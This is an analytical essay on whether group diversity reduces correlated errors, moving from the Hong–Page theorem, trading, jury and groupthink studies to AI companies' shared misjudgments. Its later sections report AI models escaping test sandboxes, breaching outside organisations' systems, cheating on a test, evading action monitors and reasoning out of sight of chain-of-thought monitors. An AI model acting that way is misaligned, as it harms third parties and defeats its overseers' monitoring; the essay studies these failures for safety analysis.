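In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls pick a random team of 50, which has a better than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers and therefore of always finding the best solution. The other team is made up of the 50 best solvers from 10,000 rolls. The best solver's number will almost certainly come up at least 50 times, so this team will be 50 copies of that solver and do no better than that solver alone.

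An employer cannot hire 50 people from six applicants. The assumption that copies add nothing is also unrealistic. Ten people painting a house would divide up the walls, but ten copies of a simple algorithm would all paint the same wall. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no real-world applications.

She also found that the theorem was false as published. If two solutions can have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can fail to find the best solution. In a reply printed in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page accepted that the paper had left out the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. He called the theorem's conditions "rather strong", and said that one purpose of such an extreme result was to find out whether a random group could ever beat a group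 of the best solvers.

One can also choose assumptions that favour ability. Romaniega proves a theorem of the same kind in which members can block one another's suggestions. Under that assumption, a less varied but more able group beats a fully varied group that is slightly less able.

### What survives

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which has held up better than the theorem. It places 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gives each a random value. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 4, 12 and 5, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next takes over from that point, until none of them can find a higher value.

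Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The random teams averaged 94.82 points, and the teams of top performers averaged 92.53. The random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. The top performers tended to use the same steps (in one trial, all nine used both 4 and 12), so they got stuck in the same places.

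Thompson attributed the random teams' success to randomness itself, because teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than typical random teams. But that measure does not closely track how many different step sizes a team can use. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many step sizes as possible, and these beat the random teams. The advantage therefore came from having more methods to try.

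However, the simulation's top performers are not experts in the ordinary sense, because the values are random and a solver who does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, some solvers did well on one problem after another. Once the values were smooth enough, teams of top performers beat the random teams, though only by about half a percent in one typical case. The random teams did better again when solvers had a wider range of steps to choose from.

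In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) noticed another reason for the random teams' success. Only 12 step sizes were available, and nearly half of the random teams of ten had all 12 between them, so they could try almost everything, which no real committee could do with a hard problem. In Reijula and Kuorikoski's own version, which gave skilled solvers a pattern to exploit, the most able teams did best when the team was small and the problem fairly simple.

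The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson says Hong and Page's results still show that choosing the best individuals doesn't logically guarantee the best team. In the simulations, variety helps most when the best individuals share blind spots and many different methods are available.

The models also assume that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it. In an experiment in *The more the merrier?*, 88% of the people who had failed to solve one hard puzzle accepted the correct answer when they saw it, but only 36% did so for another puzzle that was about equally hard. A varied team might therefore produce a sound way to align an AI system and then reject it, or produce a correct warning and ignore it.

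Many decisions about AI risk are made by voting rather than by searching for a solution. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (2025) treats a group as more diverse when its members depend less on an opinion leader. As in the earlier voting examples, outsiders with less expertise can improve a panel's verdict only if they are nearly as accurate as the experts and judge independently.

### Ethnic variety and price bubbles

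Experiments can show whether a group's variety changes how its members judge. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 experimental stock markets of six traders each. In 16 of the markets, every trader belonged to the largest local ethnic group. Each of the other 14 included at least one trader from an ethnic minority.

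The traders had all the information they needed to calculate what the stocks were worth. They saw one another in a waiting room, then traded anonymously for real money from separate cubicles. Prices matched the true values 58% better in diverse markets than in homogeneous ones. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the diverse markets scored 0.30 higher in Southeast Asia and 0.28 higher in North America.

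Traders in the ethnically uniform markets were more likely to accept offers, including offers well above a stock's true value. Levine and colleagues think that people trust the judgment of others from their own ethnic group too much, and so check it less. On this account, minority traders helped because their presence made everyone more careful, not because they contributed any special knowledge. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, says in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the most prominent effect was the fall in accuracy in the uniform markets.

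This is one of the few experiments that measured whether people made similar errors. Traders' errors were more similar in the ethnically uniform markets, but the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence on prices. If ethnic mix made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, points out that no market consisted entirely of minority traders. The diverse markets might have done better because their minority members were unusually talented. This is less likely because Levine and colleagues tested everyone's pricing before trading began and found no difference between the two kinds of market, but Varma's proposed all-minority markets would still be a useful check.

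Replication is a bigger worry. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) retested 17 claims from four prominent studies of such markets, with 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. The claims that failed concerned emotions, self-control and gender, not ethnicity, but one of them, a link between having more women in a market and smaller bubbles, closely resembles Levine and colleagues' result. FORRT's replication database records that failure in its entry *Thar SHE Blows?*. Levine and colleagues did find similar effects in two regions, but a much larger repeat of their experiment would be more convincing.

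### Juries, investors and Wikipedia editors

Samuel Sommers (2006) found signs of the same extra care in about 30 six-person mock juries that considered the case of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all white, and the others had four white and two Black members. On average, the mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes and made about four factual errors, compared with 38 minutes and seven errors for the all-white juries. White jurors on mixed juries cited more facts and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries.

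Sommers could count misstatements of the evidence but couldn't judge whether verdicts were wrong, because the correct verdict wasn't known. The case also involved race, which may have made white jurors particularly careful on racially mixed juries. Discussing whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon might not make people more careful in the same way.

Paul Gompers and colleagues studied about 3,500 venture capitalists in *The Cost of Friendship* (2016). Investors tended to team up with people who shared their ethnicity, school or former employer, and their joint investments did worse as a result. In a later article, Gompers reported that the success rate was 11.5% lower when the partners had attended the same school, and 26% to 32% lower when they shared an ethnicity. These are relative differences, so if pairs from different schools succeeded 30% of the time, pairs from the same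 school would succeed about 26.6% of the time.

Not every kind of similarity went with failure. Partners did better together when both were highly able, as measured, for example, by degrees from top universities. The researchers argue that similar partners made poorer decisions after investing, and did not simply choose worse companies. But the investors chose their own partners, so some unmeasured difference could still explain part of the gap. For instance, people might turn to old friends when nobody else wants to join a deal.

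Political variety also seems to help in some settings. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and inferred editors' politics from whether they worked more on liberal or conservative topics. Articles with a balance of committed editors from both sides had higher quality than articles whose editors leaned the same way. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in those on social issues and science.

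The mixed groups had longer debates and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, which require reliable sources. Without such rules, the same disagreements might have produced only quarrels. The study measured the quality of articles rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Topics that attract both sides may also get more attention.

### Information that groups fail to share

People with different information don't necessarily share it. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* experiments, in which the best choice becomes clear only when a group combines facts that its members hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first in 1985, asking groups of four students to choose between candidates for student president. Most groups picked the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but most picked someone else when some of the facts in that candidate's favour were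 split between members.

Groups can fail this way even if nobody is trying to conform. Suppose each of four directors has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that a fact comes up is then

1 − 0.7ᵏ,

where k is the number of directors who know it. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. If the good news about a model is common knowledge and each director has seen a different warning sign, the discussion will sound more reassuring than the evidence is.

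Li Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. This is much stronger evidence than any single experiment. It suggests that adding a well-informed outsider to a board does little good if the outsider's information never comes up in discussion.

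### Company boards

Studies of boards have mostly tested whether companies with more women directors perform better. The average difference is close to zero. Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of 3,097 companies and found a correlation of 0.01 between the share of women on a board and the company's financial performance. Corinne Post and Kris Byron (2015) combined 140 studies and found a correlation of about 0.05 with accounting returns, and a weaker one with stock-market performance. A correlation of 0.05 would account for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in returns between companies.

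These averages are strong evidence against the claim that appointing more women reliably makes a company more profitable. They are weaker evidence about how well boards judge risk, because profits also depend on competitors, prices and luck. A board that correctly stopped a dangerous product might reduce its company's profits for years. The averages could also combine boards where variety helped with others where it caused conflict or made no difference because nobody listened to the newcomers.

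### Which kind of variety matters most?

People can differ in background, training, information or method, and evidence that one kind of variety helps doesn't show that another does. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different concepts of diversity leads to unjustified inferences. For example, the problem solvers in Hong and Page's model differ only in how they search for solutions. The model would support hiring people of different nationalities only if they tended to approach the problem at hand differently.

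How much each kind of variety reduces correlation depends on where the shared errors come from. Suppose eight judges' errors come half from the evidence they all use, a quarter from a method they all use and a quarter from private mistakes:

| Change to the group | Correlation between errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| New people, same evidence and method | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| A separate method for each judge | 0.50 | 1.8 |
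| Separate evidence for each judge | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Both | 0 | 8 |

In this example, replacing all eight judges with people from eight countries would not help if the new judges all read the same report in the same way.

No experiment seems to have compared how much each of the four kinds of variety reduces correlated error. But separate information and separate methods probably reduce it most reliably, because they act directly on the causes of shared mistakes. Different training helps if it leads people to consult different evidence or analyse it differently. Nationality, ethnicity and gender are less direct guides to how people will judge, although the trading and jury experiments suggest that demographic variety can make people check one another more carefully.

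It also matters where the variety is. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated networked groups. Mixing people of different abilities worked best, but the network did better in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed together, because this preserved different ideas in different parts of the network. If the same is true of AI, an industry whose companies are internally like-minded but differ from one another could learn more than one in which every company has the same mixture of opinions.

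### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how similar people go wrong together in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He wrote that groupthink occurs when members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about examining alternatives. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for consent and pressure anyone who dissents. His examples included the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

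Janis thought that closeness was most dangerous when a group was also cut off from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who made their own preference clear. If he was right, a loyal team of company leaders working in secret for a forceful chief executive could suffer from groupthink even if its members came from ten countries.

Experiments have given the theory only weak support. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, small groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but how close the members were made no significant difference. A 1994 review by Brian Mullen and colleagues found that closeness tended to harm decisions when it meant that members liked one another, and to improve them when it meant that members were committed to the task. This may explain why results for closeness have been mixed.

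Case histories have a different weakness. Someone who starts with a famous disaster and looks for suppressed doubts will usually find some, because people suppress doubts before successful decisions too. To show that groupthink causes disasters, researchers would need to compare decisions that turned out well with decisions that turned out badly, without knowing which were which.

### The International Monetary Fund before 2008

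The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is supposed to warn its members about threats to the world economy, but it failed to warn them in time about the financial crisis of 2008. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the Fund's management, published its findings on the years 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*.

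The Fund had endorsed the policies of the countries where the crisis began. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* explains that the Fund's views on the United States closely matched those of the US Federal Reserve. The Fund overlooked how low interest rates could drive up house prices and private debt. Even after American house prices began to fall, it expected no serious effects on the financial system or on other countries. It also supported the light regulation that had let parts of finance grow unsupervised, and missed the risks building up in *shadow banking*, where firms lend like banks but aren't regulated as banks.

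The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. In the middle of that year, the IMF's managers still believed the United States had escaped a severe downturn, according to a press account of the evaluation reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011).

The evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink" and intellectual capture, meaning that staff deferred too readily to the authorities they were supposed to assess. They also blamed the staff's general assumption that a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely, and economic models that included too little about finance. They described the staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists, most of whom believed that markets would largely discipline themselves.

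Ruben Lamdany of the evaluation office later said the big question was how a thousand of the world's best economists could go so wrong. The Cord's *IMF leaders debate global economic crisis* reports that he called for changes including better governance and more openness and candour. Many staff had told the evaluators they worried about the consequences of contradicting their superiors or national authorities. Departments also shared too little information with one another, much as groups do in hidden-profile experiments.

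Some people at the Fund did see danger, including its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, who warned a gathering of central bankers in August 2005 that new financial products might have made the world riskier. The evaluators found that his warning had little influence on the Fund's work. The Fund's mistake therefore came partly from how it handled dissent.

A second evaluation that year looked at the Fund's research. *Groupthink at the IMF?* (Duck of Minerva, 2011) reports that academics and national authorities thought this research tended to reach predetermined conclusions. That fits the diagnosis of groupthink, but these are opinions about the Fund, collected after its worst failure had become public.

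Homogeneity is a plausible cause of the IMF's failure, but we can't separate its effect from other possible causes. The staff had similar training, used the same models, deferred to the same governments and had reasons to keep quiet. Any of these could have produced the error, and there was no otherwise similar institution with more varied staff to compare the IMF with. Organisations with very different staff, including commercial banks with their own money at stake, missed the crisis too. The Bank for International Settlements, also staffed largely by economists, had repeatedly warned about the growth of credit.

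The IMF's failure to foresee the crisis is weak evidence that homogeneity impairs judgment, because so many other institutions failed too. Suppose 80% of financial institutions missed the crisis, whatever their staff were like. The IMF's chance of missing it would then have been 80% if homogeneity had no effect and 100% if homogeneity made failure certain, which is only 1.25 times as high.

In response to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) pointed to new work such as an early-warning exercise, research on the links between finance and the wider economy, and mandatory checks on major financial centres. They thought the larger challenge was making sure this work led to frank discussion with governments, at least in private. If the Fund's warnings improved afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was better information, greater candour or more varied staff. A better test would compare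 forecasts that economists with different training wrote from the same data before the crisis, and check whether those with similar training made the same mistakes.

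## Have AI companies made the same mistakes about risk?

At least two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar mistake in 2026, when they trusted test environments that failed to keep their models off the internet. But a British government institute had a similar accident, so the mistake was not limited to company leaders. Nobody appears to have published a study of how correlated AI leaders' errors are, so there are only a handful of cases to judge by.

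### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a case where several companies made the same judgment, it later proved wrong, and outsiders with the same information judged correctly. The comparison with outsiders matters because evidence can mislead everyone, as the false pregnancy test misled every doctor who relied on it. If outsiders make the same mistake, the leaders' similarity is probably not its main cause.

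Companies will also share some mistakes by chance. Suppose five companies face the same 100 decisions, and each gets 10% of them wrong, independently of the others. At least two companies will be wrong on about eight of the 100, and any particular pair will both be wrong on about one. Someone who collects only famous failures will therefore find some shared ones even if the companies' errors are unrelated.

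A bad outcome doesn't prove that a judgment was bad. If a company thought a safeguard had a 5% chance of failing and it failed, the estimate may still have been right.

### Forecasts of progress

In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

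| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised scores on many tests at once, so the four surprises are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

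The forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, but taking the median could not correct their shared underestimate of AI progress.

A newer panel also seems to have expected progress to come later than it did. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. AI helped prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, a year after the forecast appeared. Spread evenly over the 15 years to 2040, a 60% chance is about 6% a year. The experts were right that this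 was more likely than not, but probably few expected it so soon.

Most of that panel's forecasts were far more modest than AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. So far, the pace of progress has been closer to what the leaders predicted. Outsiders, rather than the companies, therefore made the clearest shared forecasting error.

The comparison still makes the leaders look somewhat better than it should. They seldom give both a probability and a date for a prediction, so nobody can score them as strictly as the panel, and it is too early to check their boldest predictions. They had also seen unreleased models that most outsiders had not, so they may have judged better only because they knew more. Their being right about the speed of AI progress also doesn't show that they are right about safety.

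### Test environments that leaked

Companies test how well a model can hack by giving it exercises in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what the model can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around these limits, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

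Anthropic then audited its own tests and found that its models had entered the networks of three outside organisations, as Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. It later found a fourth incident. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The same partner built the tests in all four incidents, so the incidents are weaker evidence of a general problem at Anthropic than four unrelated accidents would be.

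Both companies had assumed that a model under test could not reach anyone else's systems, but they went wrong in different ways. OpenAI's models defeated existing controls, which a better sandbox might have prevented. Anthropic's sandbox was not isolated from the start, so the company mainly needed someone to check that it was closed.

The companies were also slow to notice the incidents. One OpenAI team saw signs of unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise what those signs meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Both companies disclosed what had happened fairly quickly once they understood it, so confidence in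 their ability to detect an accident looks more mistaken than confidence in their willingness to report one.

Quick disclosure also led Anthropic to publish a premature explanation. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A longer investigation found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

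Some outsiders had reason to expect trouble. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its Frontier Risk Report, which used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes. The companies therefore had much of the same warning as METR two months before OpenAI's accident, though they could know that models sometimes escape without knowing that a particular sandbox would fail.

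The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, made a mistake much like that of Anthropic's testing partner. It misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service, though it did no damage. AISI has no product to sell and its staff don't answer to a technology company's investors, so its mistake suggests that building reliable tests is hard for everybody, or that testers share habits that make such accidents more likely.

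One such habit is switching off a model's protections during hacking tests to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic calls this standard practice. It later found that the protections on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. This is done for a good reason, but every tester who does it depends more heavily on the sandbox.

Because the two companies tested models in similar ways, OpenAI's accident gave Anthropic a reason to search its own records. The companies then chose similar remedies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action immediately, ends the task and alerts a person.

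Anthropic also reported less serious incidents in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models working around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, with minimal effects. Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they have published so much about their failures. A company that has published nothing may have had fewer accidents, or it may not have looked as hard for them.

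### Relying on what models write down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the *chain of thought*, can help developers catch a model planning something harmful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough. The paper notes that this monitoring has so far relied partly on chains of thought. After the July incident, OpenAI put much more computing power into reading them.

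Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that chain-of-thought monitoring was promising but imperfect, and might be fragile. They urged developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

By December 2026 the method was weakening, because models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down for people to read. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

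AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The test used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its normal protections. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

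Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers also increasingly fear that reading what models write will catch fewer problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read the chain of thought would have missed the most serious of the incidents studied, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the model's targets were simulated. If another company used a similar monitor, the same kind of reasoning might mislead both monitors.

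It isn't clear that relying on written reasoning was a mistake, because a company can sensibly use a check while it works, even if the check will later fail. The mistake would be to expect it to keep working, and the companies' own researchers had reasons to doubt that it would. Tomek Korbak, who helped write the 2025 warning, later worked on OpenAI's study. If executives did count on the method lasting, they failed to listen to researchers who knew better, which is a different problem from having no researchers who knew the method might fail.

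Outsiders were mostly right that AI systems were becoming harder to oversee. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might get worse. In September, Marcus (2026) objected in *Red Alert* to reports that OpenAI was exploring a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than even AISI anticipated.

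A related hope is that alignment training will carry over to situations it didn't cover. Lindsey writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's pre-release tests also gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its four incidents. But when Anthropic added more alignment exercises to training, its models became less likely to twist evidence in a test they had not trained on.

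Anthropic's specialists had not assumed that alignment training would succeed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. This is mostly evidence about one company. We would need to know what leaders at other companies expected from their own training before calling overconfidence in alignment training a shared mistake.

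### The cases compared

| Judgment | Who made it | What happened | What outsiders thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will advance very quickly | Heads of leading American companies | Largely right so far, but their boldest dates have not arrived | Experts and superforecasters mostly expected slower progress |
| Models under test cannot reach outside systems | OpenAI, Anthropic | Wrong at both companies | METR had documented escapes, but AISI had a similar accident |
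| Staff will soon notice if something goes wrong | OpenAI, Anthropic | Signs went unrecognised for weeks at OpenAI, and Anthropic missed one incident for months | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible |
| Written reasoning will remain a useful check | OpenAI and Anthropic used it, but their leaders' expectations are unclear | Weakening, but still useful | Researchers warned that it was fragile, and AISI underestimated how fast it would weaken |
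| Alignment training will carry over to new situations | Unclear | Often carries over poorly at Anthropic | Little direct evidence |

None of the five cases fully passes the test. Misplaced trust in sandboxes comes closest, because two companies were clearly wrong and METR had published a warning. But AISI's staff made much the same mistake, so it is hard to blame on what AI leaders have in common. The slowness to notice might be a better candidate, but Hugging Face had an advantage there because it was investigating an attack on its own systems.

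### When companies judged differently

Companies have made different choices about some of the same risks. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had slowed its most advanced training that summer, but it did so in response to an accident (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, while Anthropic adds filters to its released models to block dangerous requests. Removing the material may also make a model worse at defending computers, whereas a filter leaves the ability in place for anyone who gets past it. If one approach turns out to have a serious flaw, companies using the other won't automatically share it. But Moonshot can't rely on filters, because it publishes its models' weights and other people could remove them. Its choice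 may therefore reflect how its business differs from Anthropic's more than any disagreement about the danger.

Differences between the companies can also look larger than they are. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some releases, paused some training and given certain models to selected partners first. Neither was stopping, and both had adopted the word "pacing". Two companies that pause for different lengths of time may still both believe that a short pause is enough.

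Opinion also varies within companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes senior researchers openly challenging their executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. When an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

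These disputes can change decisions, because top researchers are scarce and could easily work elsewhere. But OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and researchers who can't tell whether a colleague was fired for leaking or for dissent may keep quiet.

### Have their safety policies converged?

The companies' published safety policies have become similar in structure. Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Like most of the twelve policies METR compared, all three set thresholds for dangerous abilities and call for testing models against them. They also require stronger protections as a model approaches or crosses a threshold.

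Companies have also handled uncertainty in similar ways. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both chose caution when tests could not rule out a danger, so their agreement is not in itself a cause for concern. It also does not show that one company copied the other, since both companies' models were improving at the same tasks.

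The policies share a weak point because they all depend on tests. If tests understate what models can do, every company that uses thresholds will strengthen its protections too late. Even companies with quite different thresholds could miss the same danger. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored, so this is more than a theoretical worry.

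Similar documents don't prove that the people behind them make similar errors. Executives can apply the same rule to the same test result and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, especially when the policy leaves room for judgment. Two companies with different rules can also make the same mistake. Researchers would need the leaders' actual judgments to find out how often that happens.

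### How to measure correlated errors

A proper study would ask decision-makers at several companies many questions with definite answers, then compare their errors with one another's and with outsiders'. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, described in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A study of AI leaders could use the same method, but would need to recruit several decision-makers from each company and ask more questions about safety.

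Questions about chance events could mislead the researchers. If everyone correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and it lands heads, every forecast is off by 50 percentage points in the same direction, even though nobody has misjudged anything. It is better to ask about quantities that already exist but that nobody in the study knows. Before Anthropic searched 481 million records of tests and training for serious incidents, each executive could have written down how many incidents the search would find. Leaders could also estimate what share of planted attacks a monitor will miss.

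Participants should answer privately, before discussing the questions, and send their answers to an independent body. Otherwise one person's guess could influence the rest, and an executive might give the answer investors want to hear. Keeping the answers secret from rival companies would also reduce the legal risk that arises when competitors share sensitive information.

Outsiders used as a comparison group need access to evidence similar to what AI leaders have. Otherwise, a study could not separate errors peculiar to AI leaders from errors anyone would make with the same evidence. METR's staff would be a useful comparison group because Anthropic has given them wide access to its records and employees for an independent investigation.

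Suppose each person's error is the sum of four unrelated parts. One is common to everybody who answers, one to AI leaders at every company, and one to leaders at the same company, while the last is private. Let E, L, C and P be the variances of those parts, and T their total. If outsiders' errors vary as much as leaders' do, the correlations are:

| Pair of people | Correlation | If E = 3, L = 1, C = 2 and P = 4 |
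|---|---|---|
| Leaders at the same company | (E + L + C) / T | 0.6 |
| Leaders at different companies | (E + L) / T | 0.4 |
| A leader and an outsider | E / T | 0.3 |

The difference between the last two rows, 0.1 in this example, measures how much AI leaders' errors have in common beyond what they share with outsiders' errors. At a correlation of 0.4, five leaders from different companies would be worth about 1.9 independent judges, compared with 2.3 at 0.3. Someone who studied only company leaders would find the 0.4 correlation and might wrongly attribute all of it to the leaders' similarity to one another.

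The study would need many questions. With 25, a measured correlation of 0.4 between two people would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. With 100, the range would narrow to roughly 0.2 to 0.55. Averaging over many pairs of people would help, but asking about the same event in several ways would not, as the four AI surprises in the 2022 tournament illustrate. The researchers should also report the average error, because a correlation does not reflect a constant bias.

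Researchers could learn more by repeating the questions after senior people change jobs. If someone's errors became more like those of their new colleagues and less like those of their old ones, the company would probably be shaping their judgment. If the errors stayed the same, companies may be hiring people who already think alike.

Such a study could provide little direct evidence about judgments of catastrophic risk, because there is no series of past outcomes to check them against. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave to various long-term disasters. Leaders could therefore make independent errors about next year's test results and still make the same error about whether more powerful systems will remain under control.

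## Could incentives, shared evidence or shared AI tools explain the agreement instead?

They could explain at least part of it. Leaders who say they fear AI keep building it, and commercial incentives explain this better than personal background does. Almost anyone in their positions could reach the same view of a model from the same evidence. Selection also matters because people who think nobody should build these systems rarely try to run AI companies. The companies also increasingly rely on AI for their research and analysis, and different AI models often make the same mistakes.

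One way to separate these causes is to imagine replacing the decision-makers with people of more varied nationalities, careers and schooling. If the leaders' similarity caused their shared errors, the newcomers' errors would be less alike. The four rival causes predict something else:

| Cause | What would happen after the replacement |
|---|---|
| Incentives | The newcomers would soon make much the same decisions, whatever they believed at first |
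| Selection | Little would change if only people willing to build frontier AI took the jobs |
| Shared evidence | The newcomers would make the same mistakes from their first day, even with nothing to gain |
| Shared AI tools | They would make the same mistakes on whatever they gave the tools to analyse, but not on other questions |

### Warning of the race while running it

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both argued for slowing AI development. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's proposed limits depended on the whole industry coordinating, not on Anthropic acting alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies were preparing to go public, Anthropic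 at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

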